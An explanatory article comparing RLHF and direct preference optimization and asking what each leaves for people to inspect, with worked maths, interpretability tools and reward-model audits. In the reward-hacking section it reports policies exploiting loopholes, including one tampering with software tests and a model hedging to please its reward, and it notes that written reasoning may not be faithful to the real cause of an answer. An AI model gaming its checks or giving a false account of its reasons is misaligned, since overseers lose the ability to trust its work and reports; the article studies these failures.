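# Interpretability-efficiency trade-offs in machine learning training pipelines

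## What does a training pipeline produce that people can inspect?

A training pipeline is the series of steps that turns a neural network with random settings into a language model that answers requests. Interpretability is how well people can find out what the model has learned and why it produces its outputs. Efficiency is getting a model of a given quality at lower cost. Since 2023, many developers have shortened their pipelines, and some of the shortcuts remove a component that people could have examined on its own. The best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. Whether such a shortcut makes the model harder to understand depends partly on what people could inspect in the longer pipeline.

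### The classic pipeline

The pipeline starts with pretraining, which Xiao and Zhu (2026) describe in *Foundations of Large Language Models* as training a network to predict masked or future words in a huge amount of text. The correct answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. The resulting network contains a great deal of knowledge but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks.

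Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic way to supply that tendency, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account of it. The team turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to some 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Training then continues on one copy of the resulting model, called the policy, while another copy, the reference model, stays frozen as a baseline.

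Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to train an explicit reward model, which is a language model whose final, word-predicting layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, the reward for a given response to a given prompt.

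Getting from rankings to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(A) is the reward for response A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A has a reward of 1.2 and B has a reward of 0.2, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. In this example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss, which makes the rewards better match people's choices.

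Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between rewards matter, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Real preferences also break the assumption, according to *Lecture 8* from the teaching material published with the same book. They drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one.

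In the last stage the policy writes responses to new prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers hold the policy back with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. In the form that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives, the policy should maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single response the penalty works out as

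β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

and the KL divergence is the average of that logarithm over the responses the policy writes. If training has made a response four times as likely as it used to be, the logarithm is about 1.39. With β at 0.1, a reward of 1.2 shrinks to about 1.06. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, and a small one lets it chase the reward. *Back to Basics* (2024), a paper on simpler reinforcement learning methods for this stage, calls the penalty crucial, because optimising the reward without it makes the model's text less coherent.

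According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely go through the stages only once; developers keep revising the preference data, reward models and safety policies. A company may therefore have a series of reward models to examine, each from a different point in the policy's history.

### Reward hacking, and five places to look for it

The reward is a proxy for what people want, and the two can differ. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Examples in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) include length bias (longer answers score higher, so answers grow) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user scores higher). Reward hacking can also happen without a learned reward model, as when a policy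 whose reward comes from software tests tampers with the tests. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, and R1-Zero, a related model with extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This comparison covers one model family under one protocol, so it is at most suggestive of the effects of reinforcement learning in general.

InstructGPT had a milder problem of this kind. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and went through the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspected that contractors had followed instructions to reward humility about what one knows, that the reward model had then learned to score hedged answers higher, and that the policy had learned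 to hedge as a result. Someone checking this guess could examine five objects, though the fifth exists only for models that write out their reasoning.

1. The data. One can read the labelling instructions and count how often contractors chose a hedged response over a blunt one. There are gaps, however. Contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, yet to save money most comparisons went to a single contractor, so the dataset seldom records where a second person would have disagreed.
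2. The stated objective, meaning the formula and its settings, such as β. It is short and anyone with the mathematics can read all of it. Hedging appears nowhere in it. Any taste for hedging is inside r.
3. The explicit reward model. One can write a hedged and a blunt answer about the pumpkin, score both, and then vary the wording a little at a time.
4. The policy's internals, the numbers that the trained network computes on its way to an answer.
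5. The policy's written reasoning, or chain of thought, if it writes any before answering.

The case for keeping a reward model rests on the third item. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that evaluating reward models gives people a chance to learn which values are embedded in the technology used for alignment. Each test in their benchmark has a prompt and two responses, one of them better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. The benchmark counts how often a reward model scores the better response higher, and it requires no access to the policy. But an explicit reward model is not necessarily transparent. InstructGPT's was a neural network with six billion parameters. People can give such a model inputs and record its scores, but they can't read it the way they read a rule, and the scores cover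 only the inputs they think to try.

Written reasoning is the easiest of the five to read and perhaps the easiest to trust too much. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that reading a chain of thought does not directly use the model's internals, and they cite several studies in which the reasoning was not entirely faithful to the process that produced the answer. For example, a model could hedge about pumpkins because hedging used to score well, but give a different reason in its written reasoning.

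### Tools for looking inside the policy

Inspecting a model's internals requires special tools. Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single position in that list usually responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than the list has positions by giving each concept a direction spread across many positions. This works as long as few concepts are active at once.

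Researchers try to break down a model's activations into features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network, on them. The encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of features, and the decoder approximately rebuilds the original list from those features. The training loss adds the rebuilding error to a penalty on feature activity, so only a few features are active for any token. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature based on them.

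In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. However, 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, and the researchers called their set of features incomplete. The information an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can also matter a lot to the model's performance. Sharkey and colleagues report a test in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with versions reconstructed from 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

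A feature's name is a hypothesis until someone has tested what the feature does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) considers a feature scientifically useful only if a causal test supports its interpretation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran such a test on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They identified features that were active while a model refused a harmful request, and found that artificially increasing their activation could push the model towards refusing. They had trained their autoencoders on educational web text, although earlier work cited by Sharkey and colleagues had found that autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lack good features for refusal, while those trained on chats have them. The features an investigator finds may therefore depend on the autoencoder's training data as well as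 on the model.

Activation patching directly tests what causes an output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris, and the researcher saves its activations. It completes "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to Paris, that activation was sufficient to produce the Paris answer in that context. If it stays Rome, the relevant information was somewhere else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run shows what restores a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run shows what breaks it. Neither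 direction reveals what the two prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

### What "efficient" can mean

People call a pipeline efficient for at least six reasons, and the savings don't all bear on the same objects.

Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining. These are 2022 figures for one model, and the share would be different in a pipeline with heavier reinforcement learning, but they are a reason to ask how much compute a shortcut saves before calling it efficient.

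Memory is a separate constraint, because reinforcement learning of this kind may keep four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a network that predicts the expected reward. Each stage also needs its own code, data and tuning. Lambert thinks the most important effect of DPO and related methods is that they make it easier to experiment. Each annotated comparison costs money. Specialists are scarce, both for running reinforcement learning and for studying the resulting model. When Lincroft and colleagues gave thirteen philosophy graduate students a tool for reading a model's intermediate predictions, nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting, but the students struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. A model that writes a page of reasoning before each answer is more expensive to run on every request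 than one that writes a line, but it also gives people more to read.

Many efficiency savings remove nothing that people could inspect. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of 175 billion, which saved a lot of compute and still left a reward model to inspect. Lambert notes that in DPO, computing the reference model's probabilities once in advance halves the peak memory. However, sending each comparison to only one contractor reduced annotation work but left no record of disagreement, even though the training objective stayed the same. A trade-off between efficiency and interpretability therefore has to be shown for a particular saving and the particular thing people would inspect.

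### Two claims that often get merged

Critics of simpler pipelines tend to claim both that a simpler objective removes an object people could examine and that it makes the final model harder to understand.

A training pipeline without an explicit reward model gives people one less object to inspect, almost by definition. How much this matters is still an open question, and it depends on what people would have learned from the reward model and whether something else can replace it. The preference data are still there, and Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward implicitly, in the policy's own probabilities.

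The absence of a reward model does not prove that the final model is harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders and activation patching work on a trained network's activations, whatever loss produced them. Testing the claim would require training two policies from the same starting point on the same preferences, one with a reward model and one without, and comparing how well the same tools explain them. The result could go either way. The classic pipeline does not aim for an interpretable policy either. Sharkey and colleagues describe the current strategy as training a model solely for performance and interpreting it afterwards. The classic pipeline's reward model is a second opaque network, and a developer could delete it and leave the policy just as hard to understand.

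## What does direct preference optimization remove, and what does it save?

DPO removes the explicit reward model and the reinforcement learning but keeps the classic pipeline's objective of a high reward with a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method with the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If the subtitle is right, an investigator loses very little when the reward model is removed, because anyone who has the policy and the reference model can recompute the reward. The claim depends on a short algebraic derivation and on conditions that real training meets only partly.

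### From reward to policy and back

Suppose a developer already has a reward r(x,y) for every response y to every prompt x, and wants the policy that maximises the objective. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to a response, and ref(y|x) for the reference model's probability. The objective is the average, over the responses the policy writes, of

r(x,y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x))

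Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

log(π(y|x) / (ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)))

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The only problem is that the denominator doesn't add up to 1 over all possible responses, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), solves this. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is

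opt(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. A has a reward of 0.1, B has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies A's probability by e (about 2.72) and B's by 1, which gives 0.54 and 0.80. Their total, Z, is 1.34, so the best policy gives A about 40% and B about 60%.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it is hard to use on a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

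r(x,y) = β × log(opt(y|x) / ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. In the example, β × log(0.40/0.20) is about 0.07 for A, and β × log(0.60/0.80) is about −0.03 for B. These values differ by 0.1, as the original rewards did, although neither value equals the original reward.

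The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown optimum. Its implicit reward for a response is

r̂(x,y) = β × log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x))

and the DPO loss for a preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected))

This is the loss from reward model training, with the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to be.

### One preference pair, worked through

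Let β be 0.1 again. The chosen response has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The rejected response has a log-probability of −45 under the policy and −41 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is −0.4. The difference is 0.6, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is σ(0.6), or about 0.65, and the loss is about 0.44. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so both implicit rewards were 0, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

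The gradient tells us how training changes the policy:

gradient = −β × σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen)) × (∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x))

Moving against this gradient makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The σ term weights each pair. The weight was 0.5 at the start and is now about 0.35. It would be close to 1 for a pair that the policy ranked very wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model's text degenerate.

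The loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards. If the policy's log-probabilities had fallen to −44 for the chosen response and −49 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −0.8, and the loss would still be 0.44. But the policy would be less likely to write the chosen response than it was before training. Lambert describes this as a core problem with DPO: the probabilities of both responses fall, the rejected one's by more, and responses that nobody compared may become more likely. This isn't always bad, though. Song, Swamy and colleagues point out in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that if the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a good policy should move away from all of them.

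### What the shortcut saves

The usual comparison is with RLHF using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT.

| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Stages after supervised fine-tuning | Two: train the reward model, then the policy | One |
| Networks in use while the policy trains | Policy, reference model, reward model, value network | Policy and reference model |
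| Text generation during training | The policy keeps writing new responses | None |
| Preference data | Preference pairs | The same preference pairs |

The value network predicts the expected reward, which makes PPO's updates less noisy. Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, omit it. DPO's reference model doesn't need to stay in memory if the developer has stored its log-probabilities in advance.

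Generating text takes up much of PPO's training time, because the model has to write whole responses, one token at a time, before anything can score them. Tuning also takes time. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) lists β, learning rates and limits on update size among PPO's sensitive settings, and adds the engineering work of controlling response length and preventing reward hacking. DPO does not reduce the annotation work, however, because it needs the same comparisons and needs them before training starts.

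DPO removes the reward model, which is the main loss for someone who wants to inspect the pipeline. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classes the reward model as an independent artifact that requires its own validation, and treats its absence as the critical difference between DPO and RLHF. A smaller loss is the log of scored responses. A PPO run can record what the policy wrote at each point in training and what score it got, so a developer can read the responses whose scores are climbing. A DPO run generates no responses, so it leaves no such log unless the developer samples some separately.

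The original results made this trade-off look very favourable. Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. They then trained the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. The dialogue experiment is weaker evidence because the public PPO model they tried did no better than its base model, so they compared DPO with a substitute.

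These 2023 results come from models of at most six billion parameters, and later comparisons often found the opposite. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which two-stage methods that keep sampling from the policy beat purely offline methods like DPO.

### The argument that nothing is lost

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt as equivalent. They proved that every group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β × log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)) for some policy π, provided the reference model gives every response a positive probability. So with a flexible enough policy, DPO can represent any reward that an explicit reward model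 could, apart from the constant for each prompt.

The algebra doesn't depend on the training method. If RLHF reached its exact optimum, a developer could delete the reward model and still recover it, up to that constant, from the policy and the reference model.

Swamy and colleagues give what may be the best version of this argument. Developers usually build the reward model from the same kind of network as the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the rewards one network can represent match the policies the other can represent, and optimisation is exact, then training a reward model first produces the same policy as training the policy directly. They also point out that passing preference data through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any.

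### Where the argument breaks down

Nobody trains a language model to the exact optimum, and the model may not be able to represent it anyway. The derivation lets the policy assign any probability to any response, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so raising one probability also shifts others. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which this lowers the average reward. A prompt has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2. Nearly all the comparisons in the dataset are between the response worth 2 and the response worth 1. DPO can favor the response worth 2 over the one worth 1 only by raising θ, which makes the response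 worth 3 less likely. At θ = 0.1 the average reward has dropped to about 1.97, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help.

A separate reward model with an independent score for each response would learn that the second response is best, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ. The example shows how an explicit reward model can contain information that the DPO policy lacks. It proves that the failure is possible, but it gives little evidence of how common the failure is, because a policy with one parameter is so unlike a language model.

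DPO can also have the advantage. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO and RLHF under unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the best policy, the methods perform equally well. If only the reward model is expressive enough, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the policy is expressive enough, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because a small reward model can limit RLHF. Shi and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an example of this mismatch, since its reward model was much smaller than its largest policy.

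They find another advantage for RLHF when data is limited. In their constructed task, the reward depends on only a few of many features. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is at least on the order of 1,000 divided by the number of comparisons. A reward model trained to use few features has an error on the order of 10 × log(1,000), or about 69, divided by the same number. These figures leave out constants, and real reward models aren't usually restricted this way.

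Data coverage is a separate problem. Song and colleagues consider three responses, of which the reference model generates only the first two. Suppose β is 0.1 and DPO's implicit rewards for those two are each too low by 0.01. The gap between the rewards is still correct, so the loss is at its minimum. But each response's probability is about 10% below its optimal value, and the missing 10% goes to the third response, which no annotator has seen. RLHF samples from the policy during training, so once the policy produces the third response, it incurs an enormous KL penalty. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs a reference model that covers every response any policy might produce, while RLHF with bounded rewards needs good coverage only near the reference model. They regard the equivalence of the two methods as folklore, because it requires the implicit reward to be accurate for every response.

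They also tested adding a KL penalty to DPO, measured on fresh samples from the policy. On forum summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate from 44% to 51%, still below PPO's, and cut the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. So some of DPO's disadvantage comes from never sampling from the policy, and developers can fix that without bringing back a reward model that people could inspect.

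The Bradley-Terry assumption can also fail, but this distinguishes the methods less. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the exact requirement, which is that the log-odds of the preferences must sum to zero around any three responses (A over B, B over C, C over A). If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, both log-odds are 1, so people must prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If the real figure is 73%, no set of scores fits, even though the majority preferences still give a consistent order. A bigger network doesn't help, and the limit applies to any method that gives each response one number, including an explicit reward model.

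Pooling different people's preferences makes such failures likely. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three annotators, each of whom is consistent. From best to worst, they rank three responses 3, 1, 2; 2, 3, 1; and 1, 2, 3. A majority therefore prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), adding a response that is nobody's favourite reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. A reward model trained on the same pooled pairs with the same loss should have the same problem.

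Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only when the reference model is already good enough, because DPO rewards a policy for favouring the chosen response more than the reference model did, even if the policy still favours the rejected one. This objection seems to me weaker than they suggest, because a bad reference model is a problem for both methods. In the two-response example above, people prefer A, yet the best policy still gives B 60%. That policy is also RLHF's optimum, and the algebra recovered the correct reward difference from it. The methods differ in practice, when data are limited. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity and even preferred responses ended up with almost no probability.

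None of this explains why two-stage training so often does better when the reward model and the policy are the same size and learn from the same data. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on summarisation and found the least evidence against this one: judging a response is often simpler than writing one, so the reward model is easier to learn, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple reward models. If they are right, the explicit reward model is in one sense simpler than the policy. That is some reason to keep it for inspection, though a model that is simpler to learn isn't necessarily easier for a person to read.

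### Dropping the reference model too

Some variants of DPO also remove the reference model, partly because DPO's implicit reward divides by that model's probability. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that the reward is undefined where this probability is zero and poorly calibrated where it is small. Two well-known examples are SimPO (simple preference optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). SimPO's reward is β times the average log-probability per token under the policy, and its loss pushes the chosen response's reward above the rejected one's by a set margin. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a term that compares the odds of the two responses under the policy.

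This changes what the implicit reward means. In DPO it measures how much training has changed a response's probability, so every response starts at 0. Without a reference model, it measures how likely the response is. If the chosen response in the worked pair has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30, the policy's log-probabilities of −40 and −45 come to −2.0 and −1.5 per token, so SimPO scores the rejected response higher, while DPO scores the chosen one higher. SimPO's scores also make it hard to tell whether preference training taught a model to hedge, because a hedged answer might score well because annotators liked it or only because its phrases are common in ordinary text.

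An investigator can often recover the baseline, because the model from before preference training usually still exists. Comparing its probabilities with those of the trained model shows what changed. But the loss no longer fits that comparison to people's choices, so there is less reason to interpret it as a reward.

The extra saving is small if a developer would have stored the reference log-probabilities anyway. The effect on quality depends on the variant. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length. The win rate was 13% before preference training, 25% with DPO, 26% with SimPO and 17% with ORPO. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the difference between DPO and SimPO was within the margin of error.

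### Who uses what

DPO spread quickly among developers who publish their recipes. Lambert lists Zephyr-β in 2023, followed by Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nemotron 4 340B. He also describes the preference data for two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which both use DPO-type training. For both, the chosen responses come from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion. The implicit reward of a policy trained on such pairs reflects the differences between a large model's writing and a small one's, which may not match what people want.

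Swamy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most capable models are almost always trained using a reward model and then reinforcement learning. They cite Llama 3, which is also on Lambert's list of DPO models. Both descriptions are partly right, because Meta trained a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning, and then used DPO for the preference stage. A pipeline that uses DPO can therefore still produce a reward model to inspect.

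Reasoning models have given developers another reason to keep reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says DPO's main downside is that it can learn only from preference data, while other methods can use any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is correct. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 both relied on reinforcement learning of this general kind. The well-documented DPO recipes are mostly for open models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to what the largest companies do in 2026.

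## What has been learned by examining separate reward models?

Examining separate reward models has so far mostly revealed their faults. This is useful because a developer can try to fix a fault before the policy learns to exploit it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on all three. It also found that scores can depend on the order of the answers and on which language model's style a response resembles.

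Researchers only recently started looking for such faults systematically. Before 2024, they usually tested a reward model on held-out parts of existing preference datasets, where disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to roughly 60–70%. The benchmark by Lambert and colleagues covered more than 80 public models and included trick questions, some with a polished response to a slightly different prompt. The top-ranked model got 77% of the harder chat comparisons right, while several others in the top twenty got about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

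### Why a reward model is easier to study than a policy

In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) gives three reasons why these models are convenient to study. First, a reward model outputs one number, whereas a policy outputs a distribution over tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Second, the last step of a reward model's calculation is the same for every input. Third, preference data already come in pairs of responses to the same prompt, which activation patching needs.

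That last step is

r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at the final token after the last layer, w is a fixed list of weights called the readout vector, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. Each layer of the network has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, and h is the final total. The reward therefore splits into one term for each part:

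r = w · (starting activations) + the sum of w · (each part's output) + b

Suppose w is (2, −1), b is 0 and the starting activations are (0.1, 0.2). One part adds (0.5, 0.1) and another adds (0.2, 0.7), so h is (0.8, 1.0) and the reward is 0.6. Multiplying each of the three by w gives their contributions to the reward: 0 from the starting activations, 0.9 from the first part and −0.3 from the second. Multiplying a sparse autoencoder's features by w likewise gives a first estimate of whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, without running the model on any text. Nadaf has not yet tested how much of the reward such features explain.

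### Scoring every one-word answer

Some of the most striking findings came from reward models' outputs alone. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and vocabularies of roughly 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The search covered every single-token answer to this question, so the results don't depend on which answers the researchers thought to try.

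Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results. One scored "LOVE" highest, followed by words like "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The other scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The first model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the second's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Part of the difference may come from their base models, which were Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2.

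Both models gave some of their lowest scores to words for minority groups. In the second model, "homosexuals" ranked second from last in the whole vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mostly in unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. A search for the lowest-scoring short strings in one model supports this. It found strings containing "Jews" among the answers to both questions, one about the greatest thing ever and the other about the worst. If the model had simply associated the word with bad things, it should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question. However, the developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm the cause.

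To find out whether people share these rankings, the team used 1.8 million comparisons of more than 7,000 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. On average, a reward model and the human ranking agreed on the order of roughly 65% of item pairs, while two reward models agreed on about 78% (converted from the reported rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.55). The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, and the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The visitors are volunteers and not a representative sample, so the exact gap means little, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

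Christian and colleagues conclude that DPO has a real disadvantage, because it leaves no separate reward model to search in this way. They ranked tokens by a fine-tuned policy's probabilities instead, and report that this mostly brought up common words such as "The" and "A". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because in their appendix's rankings for ten Gemma models, "Love" comes first for four of the five instruction-tuned ones. They also acknowledge that a different prompt might have given more comparable results.

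The lowest-ranked answers are a better argument for the reward model. The policies' least likely answers were scraps of code and foreign words, whereas the reward models penalized slurs and minority groups. A policy gives a low probability to anything unlikely to come next, so an offensive answer doesn't stand out from an irrelevant one. But the researchers didn't divide the policies' probabilities by a reference model's, as DPO's implicit reward does, so they didn't test the closest substitute for a reward model.

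One-word answers are also a narrow test, since real responses have hundreds of tokens. Scoring every longer answer is impossible in practice, because even two-token answers number about 16 billion with the smaller vocabulary. Christian and colleagues therefore used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. In the model that gave a high score to "LOVE", the word scored 4.6 by itself and 9.0 with asterisks on both sides, which mark bold text in the formatting language Markdown. A search limited to single tokens would have missed this difference, which means a 99% chance that a person would prefer the version with asterisks if the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model.

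### Where in the network does a score come from?

Nadaf applied the decomposition along the readout vector to two open eight-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, using about 695 preference pairs for each. In both, the MLP in the last of the 32 layers was one of the ten largest contributors for at least 96% of the pairs in each category reported. In Skywork, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

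Activation patching did not support the conclusion that the last few layers decide the reward. Nadaf replaced one part's activations on the chosen response with those from the rejected response and measured how much the reward changed. Repeating this for all 64 parts gave a ranking by causal effect, which could be compared with the ranking by contribution. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings are identical, and 0 that they are unrelated. The average correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. For one Skywork pair, the last MLP contributed 5.6 points to the reward, more than any other part, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the reward by 30 points.

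Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other parts of the network can compensate for a late MLP but nothing later can replace an early layer's missing output. The two methods also measure different things, since the contributions cover only the final token while patching replaces activations at every token. Replacing the first layer's output with that from another response changes much of the information later layers receive, so a large effect there doesn't show that the first layer evaluates the response.

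The correlations also come from only three preference pairs per model, and the six individual values range from −0.445 to 0.125. Patching all the parts for one pair took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 10 seconds for the decomposition, so patching all 695 pairs would have taken about two weeks per model. Three pairs are enough to show that a large contribution need not mean a large effect, but too few to estimate how often the two diverge. An investigator can therefore use decomposition to choose which parts to test, but still has to patch them before claiming to know a cause.

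Interventions can mislead as well. Nadaf found a direction in Skywork's activations for each of six concepts and added each direction to the activations. All six raised the reward, including those for confidence (by about 0.77 points per unit) and hedging (by 0.71). They may share something unrelated to any one concept, such as general fluency. Someone who suspected that InstructGPT's reward model favoured hedged answers about pumpkins could have run only the hedging test and taken the result as confirmation.

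### Explanations in words

Most people checking a reward model would rather read a sentence than a table of contributions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write such sentences. The explainer is given two responses, told which one the reward model scored higher, and names a behaviour that may account for the difference, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. To test the explanation, the researchers have another language model add the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and remove it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the first response's score should rise and the second's should fall.

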